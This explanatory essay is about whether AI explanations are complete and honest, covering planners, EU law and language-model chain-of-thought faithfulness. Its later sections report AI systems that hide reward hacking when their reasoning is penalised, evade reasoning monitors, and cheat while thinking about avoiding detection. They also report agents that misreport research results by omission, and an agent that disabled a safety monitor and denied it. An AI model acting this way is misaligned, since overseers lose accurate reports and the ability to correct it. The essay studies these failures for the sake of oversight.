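Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent moves Dana's appointment from Tuesday to Friday. Another patient urgently needed a slot. Of the eight patients with appointments that Tuesday, the agent picked Dana because her file shows two missed appointments. It also checked that a room was free on Friday. When Dana asks why it moved her appointment, it could do any of four things:

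| Act | The agent's reply | What Dana believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a reason she doesn't need | "Another patient urgently needed a slot, and I moved yours because you have missed two appointments." | Nothing false. She hasn't heard about the room, but it makes no difference to her. |
| Withholding a reason openly | The same, plus "I can't tell you what was wrong with the other patient." | Nothing false. She knows there is something she hasn't heard. |
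| Misleading with a true statement | "Another patient urgently needed a slot." | Her own record had nothing to do with it. |
| Stating a false reason | "The doctor is away on Tuesday." | The doctor is away, and her record had nothing to do with it. |

Suppose the clinic itself had cancelled one of the two "missed" appointments. Dana can have her file corrected after either of the first two replies, but after either of the others she doesn't know there is anything to correct, and the agent will probably move her again.

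An omission is misleading if it leads the listener to believe something false that matters to what she does next. This test doesn't depend on intent, so an agent that always gives the same type of reason can mislead people without anyone having planned it. *Truthful AI* (2021) takes a similar approach to lies. A human lie is usually defined as an intentional falsehood that the speaker doesn't believe, but it is often unclear what an AI system believes or intends. The paper therefore counts an AI system's false statement as a lie if some process has strongly selected the statement for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure for it to be true.

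One can apply the ordinary definition more directly to a BDI agent by checking its statements against its stored beliefs. *Truthful AI* also raises the possibility of building systems that never contradict their beliefs. Such an agent would never tell Dana that the doctor was away, but it could still tell her only about the other patient.

### Why silence about a reason can mislead

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can convey things they never state. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, which Grice described using four groups of maxims:

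- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Dana's mistake came from relying on these maxims. She asked why the agent moved her appointment, and it told her about another patient. Since a cooperative speaker would have mentioned her own record if it had played a part, she concluded that it hadn't. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. The agent obeyed the maxim of Quality, since its statement was true, but broke the maxim of Quantity without telling her.

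The same maxim permits the agent not to mention the free room, because a speaker should not give more information than the listener needs. Whether an answer is complete also depends on the question. If Dana had asked only whether there had been an emergency, "Another patient urgently needed a slot" would have been a full answer.

Grice called open withholding "opting out." His example is a speaker who says that his lips are sealed. Someone who hears this can no longer infer that there is nothing more to tell. The scheduling agent could therefore avoid misleading Dana by adding, "There was also a reason for choosing your appointment." With this short addition, she would also know what to ask next.

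A listener who doesn't expect cooperation won't draw these conclusions. For example, if Dana knew that the agent always gave exactly one reason, she wouldn't infer anything from not hearing a second. Telling people how an agent selects its reasons makes its omissions less misleading, provided they remember what they were told.

### How a false reason can make an explanation shorter

Model reconciliation rules out corrections that the agent believes to be false, but not misleading omissions. Sreedharan and colleagues note that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, because they may rely on the listener's remaining false beliefs. For example, the Fetch robot's shortest explanation worked only because the listener didn't know that moving also requires a lowered torso.

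True corrections can make a bad plan look good. Suppose a robot takes a seven-minute route, and the listener wrongly thinks that a four-minute route is open and a five-minute route is closed. If the robot tells her only that the four-minute route is closed, she will think its seven-minute route is the best one, although the five-minute route is open and she could have told the robot to take it. Requiring a monotonic explanation would prevent this, because such an explanation must still hold whatever else she learns about the robot's model.

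Without the rule against false corrections, explanations can be shorter still. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a roundabout path, and the other asks why, because an old map shows a direct way through a door. The door works, but rubble blocks the ways beyond it. Reporting just one pile of rubble doesn't explain the path, because the map still shows other ways through.

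Suppose there are three piles, each blocking one of three short routes that begin at the door. A complete explanation made of true corrections has to mention all three piles. The false correction "The door is blocked" rules out all three routes, so it meets the definition of completeness by itself and fails only the requirement that corrections be true.

This advantage is general because the true corrections are a subset of all possible corrections. The shortest explanation drawn from all possible corrections is therefore never longer than the shortest true one. A planner that is allowed to invent obstacles can also justify any plan that works, however wasteful, by inventing an obstacle to each better plan.

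A good lie may be harder to find than a good true explanation, though. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that if the agent can change anything in the listener's model, it has to search many more possible versions of that model. They suggest several ways to narrow the search, such as allowing only lies that remove something from the model.

### Whether an agent should ever give a false reason

The argument for permitting such lies is that they can help the listener. In a rescue, communication may be slow, and interpreting a long explanation takes time that a teammate could spend searching for survivors. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that an agent may lie simply because it has found that doing so serves the team's goal, without any malicious intent or misunderstanding of what people want.

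Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where some people have long defended deception. A Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from their patients, because many have got worse after hearing the truth. But support for such practices has declined among doctors and patients. The ethical guidance the paper cites allows even placebos only in rare cases, where the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription.

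One objection is that the agent may be wrong about what helps. Sreedharan and colleagues mention faulty sensors, changed circumstances and factors the agent overlooked as possible causes. They expect people to judge a teammate that lied and caused harm more harshly than one that made an honest mistake. A false reason can also affect decisions that the agent never considered. A rescuer who believes the door is blocked won't use it to reach a room just behind it, even if someone is trapped there.

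Lying also prevents the listener from correcting the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, an assistant that helps a fire commander make plans. It explained one plan by saying that the fire chief must be alerted before anyone deploys large engines or rescuers. The commander agreed about the rescuers but not about the engines, so RADAR changed its own model and made a new plan. Such an objection doesn't help if the agent gave a false reason. A teammate who replies that the door is fine has refuted something the agent never believed, and the agent's real reasons remain unexamined.

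Deceptive explanations can also undermine other explanations. The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote of the "cumulative harm" of placebos, which depend on a trust that erodes as people learn how common deception is. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty. The paper argues that explanations would lose their purpose if robots only ever gave such accounts. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that whether an AI may lie in a negotiation depends on whether the situation invites trust. By that criterion, lying in an explanation is hard to justify, because an agent that offers an explanation is asking the listener to believe it.

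The rescue example also has a better solution. The searcher could say that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. This is true and as short as the lie. The searcher may not have thought about the building that way, but the statement summarizes the rubble that did determine the path. The search for corrections would not find this statement, since it covers only individual items in the model. An agent that can summarize has much less need to lie for brevity.

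Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed 147 people online about such behavior. In one version, the participant misled a human teammate. In another, a robot misled its human teammate, and in the third, the participant misled a robot. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the behavior was fine because it served the team.

People were fairly receptive to lying about the door, especially to a robot teammate, which about 60% approved of. When told that the teammate would probably find out, people still approved of lying to a robot but no longer of lying to a human. The true summary about the two blocks was more popular. Even with a human teammate, more than half approved and only 15% objected.

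Across all the scenarios, opinions on misleading a teammate were divided, with many people clearly on each side. They judged misleading a person similarly whether a robot or another person did it. The survey probably overstates support for lying, because its statements assumed that the lie would help, which an agent can't know. Nobody in the study was actually deceived, either. People were most tolerant when the teammate wouldn't find out, which an agent with a good log can't promise.

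### Reasons an agent may have to keep private

An agent can have good grounds for withholding a reason, and these grounds often concern other people. For example, Dana has no right to know the other patient's diagnosis, even though it was the main reason the agent needed a slot.

In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2020), Kraus, Azaria and colleagues discuss decisions that affect several people with different preferences. A person who sees only her own result may not know the system's goal. Kraus and colleagues propose that explanations aim to increase her satisfaction, taking into account the decision, everyone's preferences, and factors such as fairness, envy and privacy.

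These considerations can conflict. The agent could show Dana that it was fair by comparing her attendance record with those of the other seven patients, but that would reveal their records. It could instead tell her that she had missed the most appointments of the eight, which explains the choice while revealing little about any other patient. But if only two patients had appointments that day, Dana could work out that the other patient had missed at most one.

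Aiming to satisfy people is also risky. Dana might be more satisfied to hear "Another patient urgently needed a slot" than to hear about her own record, because the first explanation misleads her. An agent that tries to satisfy people therefore needs a separate rule against misleading them.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version of RADAR for several commanders, each of whom may have private information. The system works out an explanation for the whole group, then shows each commander only the parts that she doesn't already know and that aren't private to somebody else. The plan may still look wrong to her, and unless the system marks where it removed something, she can't tell whether it made a mistake or withheld a colleague's private information.

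Security is another reason to withhold an explanation. In an example from the same book, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, which are split evenly between factories A and B. A friendly observer can see which factory each package comes from, but an adversary can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friendly observer knows which two it has, while the adversary can't tell which of six possible pairs it has. Publicly explaining the truck's goal would reveal the pair to the adversary too, so the truck should explain itself only to the friendly observer.

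A refusal to explain can reveal information. If the scheduling agent says "I can't discuss the other patient's condition" only when the condition is embarrassing, anyone who hears this learns that it is embarrassing. To avoid this, the agent has to refuse in the same words whatever the condition. Sreedharan and colleagues found a similar weakness in plans meant to hide a robot's goal. An adversary who has the planning program can run it with each possible goal and see which one produces the observed behavior. To prevent this, they have the robot plan for a randomly chosen decoy goal, while making sure that the resulting observations also fit a plan for its real goal.

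### When silence counts as bad news

Listeners can sometimes force an agent to reveal its reasons by distrusting its silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about what they are selling.

Suppose a booking agent recommends a hotel, and the user asks whether a commission influenced the choice. She knows that the hotel pays a commission of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, and thinks each equally likely. The higher she thinks the commission is, the less she trusts the recommendation, so the agent wants her estimate to be low. It can prove the true figure by showing her the contract, or say nothing, but it can't forge a contract.

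If all agents stayed silent, her estimate would be the average, 10%. An agent with a commission of 0 or 5% would do better by showing its contract. Once she realizes this, silence tells her that the commission is at least 10%, and the argument repeats:

| Commissions that silence could mean | Her estimate | Who would do better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20% | 10% | Agents with 0 or 5% |
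| 10, 15, 20% | 15% | Agents with 10% |
| 15, 20% | 17.5% | Agents with 15% |
| 20% | 20% | Nobody |

In the end, only agents with the highest commission have no reason to disclose it, and she can infer their commission from their silence, so the law doesn't have to require disclosure.

The argument fails if the user isn't sure that the agent has the information. Suppose five out of ten booking agents have no record of their commissions, which average 10%, and the other five have one commission each from the list. If the two with records of 15% and 20% also stay silent, the seven silent agents have an average commission of about 12%. An agent with 10% still gains by disclosing, but one with 15% does better by staying silent, because the user can't distinguish it from the agents that have no record.

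Privacy has the same effect. If some agents aren't allowed to reveal their reasons, people can't treat every refusal to explain as an admission that the agent has something to hide, and agents that do have something to hide can claim to be protecting somebody.

The argument also fails if the agent can lie, since every agent would then claim a commission of zero. So besides preventing lies, a rule against false statements lets listeners draw conclusions from an agent's silence.

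Finally, the listener has to know what is missing. The hotel user knows that commissions exist, but Dana doesn't know that the agent looks at missed appointments, so she doesn't notice that it hasn't mentioned them. This is common because a person who asks for an explanation usually doesn't know which reasons the agent could have had. Even if she is suspicious, an agent with a fixed rule for selecting reasons won't respond to her suspicion unless its owner changes the rule. In these cases people need a right to ask for the reasons and somebody who can check the answer.

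### What European law requires

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, but argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

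The score it gave her indicated very good credit, although she had been refused the contract because an assessment found the opposite. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information she received was false. The score apparently came from a different calculation than the one that led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that the EU's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

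Under the ruling, then, the fullest possible account is not an adequate explanation by itself, and whatever the company says must describe the procedure it actually used. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, a company might tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could use that answer to challenge the decision, which the court regards as the main purpose of the right. The answer could still mislead her if the company chose a harmless factor and did not mention a more troubling one, such as her sex. The court provides some protection against this by requiring that she be able to understand which of her data the company used.

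If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with EU law. This procedure addresses the weakness in the disclosure argument, because someone other than the company checks whether it is withholding a real secret.

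The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act's *Article 86* is broader in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. A person can invoke it if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, so the explanation is partial by design. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

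Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left it unchanged but postponed other parts of the act. These include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). On a strict reading, no Annex III system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can rely on Article 86. One could reply that the article refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III and that the list already exists.

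Many older systems may remain exempt even after that date. The amended act generally covers a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that kept its old credit-scoring system unchanged might therefore never have to explain a decision under Article 86. If the system made the decision by itself, the customer could still rely on the right the court recognized in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

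## Explanations from language-model agents

The EU's court recognized a right to hear about the procedure a company actually applied. The company can honor that right only if it can find out what the procedure was. A company that uses a scoring formula or a BDI agent can look it up. Many newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, a word or part of a word at a time. Such an agent has a prompt, which contains its instructions and whatever it has read so far, and billions of learned numbers that turn the prompt into the next word. It has no list of beliefs and goals for the company to look up.

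A language-model agent can explain itself, usually more fluently than a BDI agent can. But it produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, whereas a BDI agent uses a program that retrieves stored reasons. Nothing in the language model's process guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the decision.

### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to choose between two laptops, A and B, and mentions in passing that the head teacher likes B. The agent chooses B. Without the remark, it would have chosen A. Four different things are easy to confuse here:

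- **The computation** is the arithmetic that turned the prompt into a choice. The remark about the head teacher affected it.
- **The stated reasoning** is the text the model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought. In this case it compares prices and battery life and doesn't mention the head teacher.
- **The summary** is a shortened version of the stated reasoning for the user to read, such as "Compared both laptops on price and battery life."
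- **The later explanation** is what the agent replies if the secretary asks why it chose B. It might reply that B has a better warranty, although the stated reasoning never mentioned warranties.

Reasoning that a language-model agent writes before making a choice can influence that choice, because the model reads what it has written so far as it continues. An explanation written afterward is the result of a new computation about a decision the agent has already made, so it can't have influenced that decision.

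The three standards of completeness apply to these in different ways. The standard of including all stored arguments fits the summary best, because the stated reasoning is a text full of arguments and a reader can check whether the summary covers them all. But a summary can meet that standard and still leave out the head teacher, because the model used the remark without writing about it, much as the rescue robot used energy figures that never entered its goal memory. The computation includes everything that mattered, but only as a vast number of multiplications, and nobody can tell just by looking which of them amount to a reason.

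Halpern and Pearl's standard requires a causal model, which nobody can write out in full for a large language model. One can still test single causes by changing the prompt. If the secretary deletes her remark and the agent then chooses A instead of B, the remark was a cause of the original choice. The prices and battery life were the same both times, so they weren't enough to produce the choice of B, and an explanation that gives only those is at best partial.

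Under model reconciliation, an explanation is complete if B looks like the best choice to the secretary after she hears it. Citing the warranty may well meet this standard. A language model can easily find a true fact that favours an option, so it can often meet the standard with an explanation that is unrelated to how it chose.

### The hint test

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this method. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to difficult reasoning tasks, such as attributing an answer to an expert or giving worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them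 in their stated reasoning.

Later researchers turned the method into a standard test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the case only if the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

The model's score is

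$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

For example, a model may answer correctly that Jupiter has a shorter day than Earth, Mars or Venus. If the user adds that a professor believes the answer is Mars, the model may switch to Mars and write that small planets spin faster. It then fails the test on this question because its explanation doesn't mention the professor's opinion. If it had still answered Jupiter, the question wouldn't count, because there would be no influence to acknowledge.

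In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Rewarding the models for correct results raised these rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

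Young ran a much larger test on 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints included an answer suggested by the user, an answer hidden in metadata, and information the model should not ethically have had. A hint influenced 10,276 of the 41,832 answers.

| What was tested | Influenced answers where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
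|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic's test, 2025) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Anthropic's test, 2025) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of Young's 12 models | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |
| Hints appealing to consistency, across the 12 | 35.5% |
| Hints appealing to the user's opinion, across the 12 | 53.9% |

A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Differences in grading may account for part of the large rise in faithfulness that the table shows within a year. To decide whether a passage acknowledged a hint, Young used a search for typical phrases followed by a panel of three language models. When he graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.06, where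 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Grading probably cannot explain the 50-point gap between his best and worst models, but it could easily explain a ten-point gap between two studies.

Young also compared the stated reasoning with the final answers by searching for keywords. About 87.5% of the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. So in at least about 59% of cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint and the answer didn't. Young thinks the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and seldom describe how the model reached them, though this would leave the user just as uninformed.

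Averages can also hide a pattern in what a model leaves out. Young mentions an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This pattern works like a BDI agent's selection rule, except that nobody designed it and no user would know about it.

### What a missing hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right if faithful means sound. The hint test checks for one omission, so it measures what Kulesza and colleagues call completeness. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to reconsider an option it had dismissed, and the model then changes its answer because it finds a good argument for that option. Reasoning that contains only the argument omits the hint's role,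 so it is a partial explanation, but everything in it may be true.

A model might instead settle on Mars first and then write an argument about small planets that had no effect on its answer. The hint test gives this model the same score as one whose argument did affect its answer, so telling them apart requires interfering with the reasoning itself. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it, and then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the argument, the argument probably didn't produce it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks, so a model whose reasoning affects its answers on one kind of problem may write reasoning that has no effect on another.

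Some failures are worse than omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers. These statements were false, so the objection doesn't excuse them.

A good score is also limited evidence, because the test covers only cues that the researcher planted and knows to look for. If a model acknowledges 90% of planted hints, it doesn't follow that it has given 90% of its reasons, since nobody has a list of the others. In the laptop example, the secretary would have to suspect that her own remark had an effect before she could test it.

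Stated reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor can work even if the text doesn't match the computation exactly, as long as the text reveals the behavior that matters for safety. For example, a monitor that looks for cheating can still work if the model doesn't mention a professor's opinion, but not if the model stops writing about its cheating.

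### Penalizing what a model writes

An accident at Google shows how training can stop a model from doing this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting the reward for a task without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

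Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

To see what these percentages mean together, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking:

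| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. Someone monitoring the run by searching for those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter.

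In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though the runs were few and small in scale, and this one was not part of any model that Google released. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, OpenAI researchers had already found in 2025 that models penalized for what they write can learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving.

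If a developer penalizes an agent whenever it mentions a certain reason, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer acting on the reason or by no longer mentioning it, and the second is often easier. This can happen even when the penalty isn't aimed at bad behavior. In Winikoff's study, full explanations of the pancake flip made people less confident that the robot had acted correctly. Training a language model on such ratings would teach it to leave out whatever made people doubt it, including reasons they ought to doubt.

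Changing what an agent reports is safer with a BDI agent, because one program makes the decisions and another selects what to report. Its owner can change the selection rule without affecting the decisions or the log. A language model uses its stated reasoning to reach a decision, and that reasoning is also the only readable record of how it did so. Training that changes the stated reasoning may therefore also change how the model makes decisions, or the record may no longer match how it makes them.

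Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, and urges other developers to keep reasoning transparent too. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this policy but thinks monitoring is getting harder anyway, perhaps partly because of indirect pressure. For example, a developer who rewards only tidy, reassuring answers might unintentionally make the reasoning tidier too.

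Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when they have an incentive to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Google's report, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, but its performance on hard tasks suffers when it does so. If that holds for other models, stated reasoning will be most informative on difficult tasks, where a model has to write its reasoning down to succeed.

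### Agents' reports on their own work

Agents that work for hours typically hand over a report at the end, and many users read nothing else. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared such reports with what the agents had done. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to each of two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, and the researchers compared the new method's results with those of a recent human invention the model had never seen.

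Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable's method did not improve performance. Both models reported better results than these, partly because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky ones. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, and a report that gives only this score makes the method look like a small success.

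The reruns would falsely raise both models' scores, and both models wrote this in their working transcripts. Fable described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on, and didn't make clear that the methods had little effect.

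Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. But they mislead by omission, since a reader would take each method for a real advance and might spend money on it. The researchers couldn't tell how far the models were cheating deliberately, confused, or incoherent, but the reader would end up with the same false belief in each case.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was probably trained on data that included the human method. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method but did not mention this in its report. The researchers noticed because Astra had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation. In each of these cases, they found the missing reason in the agent's transcript, which was more complete than the report it wrote afterward.

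Some reports by agents contain falsehoods. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a monitor from a program and then told the programmer it had not.

### Summaries in place of full reasoning

If a model's reasoning is more informative than its report, users have a reason to want to see the reasoning. Companies often show them a summary instead and keep the full reasoning for their own monitors or selected outsiders. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought before release.

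METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks that the model Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if attempts in which Sol cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number reliable. Someone who saw only the finished work and did not know where Sol had cheated could have overestimated this length more than twentyfold.

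There is a reasonable argument for showing users a summary of a model's reasoning. Users may want reasoning that is short, polite and free of other people's private data, and a developer who showed them the full text would be tempted to train the model to write it that way. The Google accident suggests the harm such training could do. With a separate summary, the developer can make the visible text presentable without changing the reasoning. A summary is also easier to read than pages of false starts.

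The drawback is that the user can't check what the summary leaves out. She is in much the same position as the Austrian customer whose credit score was a trade secret, and a similar arrangement would help her, with someone other than the company comparing summaries with the full reasoning. A straightforward test would be to plant hints, select the cases in which the full reasoning mentions them, and count how many of the summaries still do. This would measure what the summaries lose separately from what the model never wrote down.

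### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to get fuller accounts from a model by rewarding it for admitting violations. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-5 to confess, when asked, to any violations of its instructions or policies that it committed while producing its latest response. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* explains why they did this. Developers reward a model's ordinary answers for several things, such as correctness, style and safety, so the model may learn to produce an answer that seems to meet all these criteria but hides a shortcut.

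The confession is a second output, and its separate reward depends only on honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got for cheating and earns another for admitting it.

This reverses the incentive in the Google accident, where the model lost something by mentioning a shortcut. Here the model can mention a shortcut without losing anything, so it gains nothing by concealing it. If the secretary's laptop agent had been told to ignore personal preferences, for example, it could recommend B, collect its reward for a convincing recommendation, and then admit that it had followed the head teacher's preference.

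*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the trained model revealed its violations when asked. The main difficulty is judging whether a confession is honest. If the judge can't find out what the model did, it can only reward confessions that sound honest, and the model may learn to produce those. The OpenAI researchers argue that rewarding honesty alone is less likely to cause this problem than the usual mixture of rewards, but they only hypothesize that such training will lead to maximally honest confessions.

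A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognize as a violation. Even a perfect confession would be a complete list of violations, but it may not explain the agent's decision. If nobody had told the laptop agent to ignore personal preferences, it would have nothing to confess, and the secretary still wouldn't know why it chose B.

### Training models to describe their own computations

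Confession training depends on what a model can report about its behavior. Other researchers are trying to train models to report on the computation itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first used existing techniques for analyzing a model's internals to find out what was going on in it. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, written as explanations, and tested whether they could answer new questions of three kinds:

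- what information an internal feature of the model represents
- how one part of its internal activity affects another
- which parts of the input influenced the output.

Someone who wants to know about the head teacher's remark would ask the last kind of question. If the method worked reliably, she could ask which words in her message had changed the choice, instead of guessing which ones to delete.

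The models gave useful answers to questions they hadn't seen in training, and a model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal states in a way an outsider can't. This is encouraging because an outsider's explanation may be plausible without being accurate. But the correct answers used in training came from the existing techniques, so if those techniques overlook a kind of influence, the training doesn't teach the model to report it.

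*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without needing correct answers. One component turns a set of activations into a description in ordinary language, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both together, and judge a description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations.

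This amounts to a further standard of completeness, under which a description leaves nothing out if the second component can rebuild the activations from it exactly. However, a person could still misunderstand a description that meets this standard. In principle, the two components could come to use ordinary words as a private code without making the reconstruction any worse. This is plausible because Roger and Greenblatt, whose work Young cites, found that language models can hide information in stated reasoning that looks normal to a reader.

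The method has revealed things that models didn't write. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, which no stated reason would have explained. The descriptions helped researchers trace this behavior to particular training data.

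Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, cites the best evidence that such descriptions can be faithful, which is that a model's output changed when researchers edited a description and fed the result back into the model. He adds that this shows a causal connection only in specific examples. The descriptions can contain false claims, and they vary with the layer of the model, or stage of its computation, being examined. He recommends independent checks even on recurring themes. He also worries that, as in the Google accident but at a deeper level, models would learn to satisfy the reader if developers rewarded them for harmless-looking descriptions.

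### Moving the reasoning into a program

For some tasks, an agent can avoid these difficulties by having an ordinary interpreter, rather than the language model, work out the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program or a set of logical rules, which the interpreter then runs. The program is a faithful account of how the system got from the translated question to the answer, because running the program produced the answer.

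The laptop agent could work this way by translating the secretary's message into a scoring rule, perhaps with points for price, battery life and the head teacher's preference, which the program would add up. The secretary could read the rule, find the points for the head teacher's preference, delete them and run the program again. The earlier definitions would then apply much as they do to a BDI agent, because there would be a stored set of reasons to compare an explanation with.

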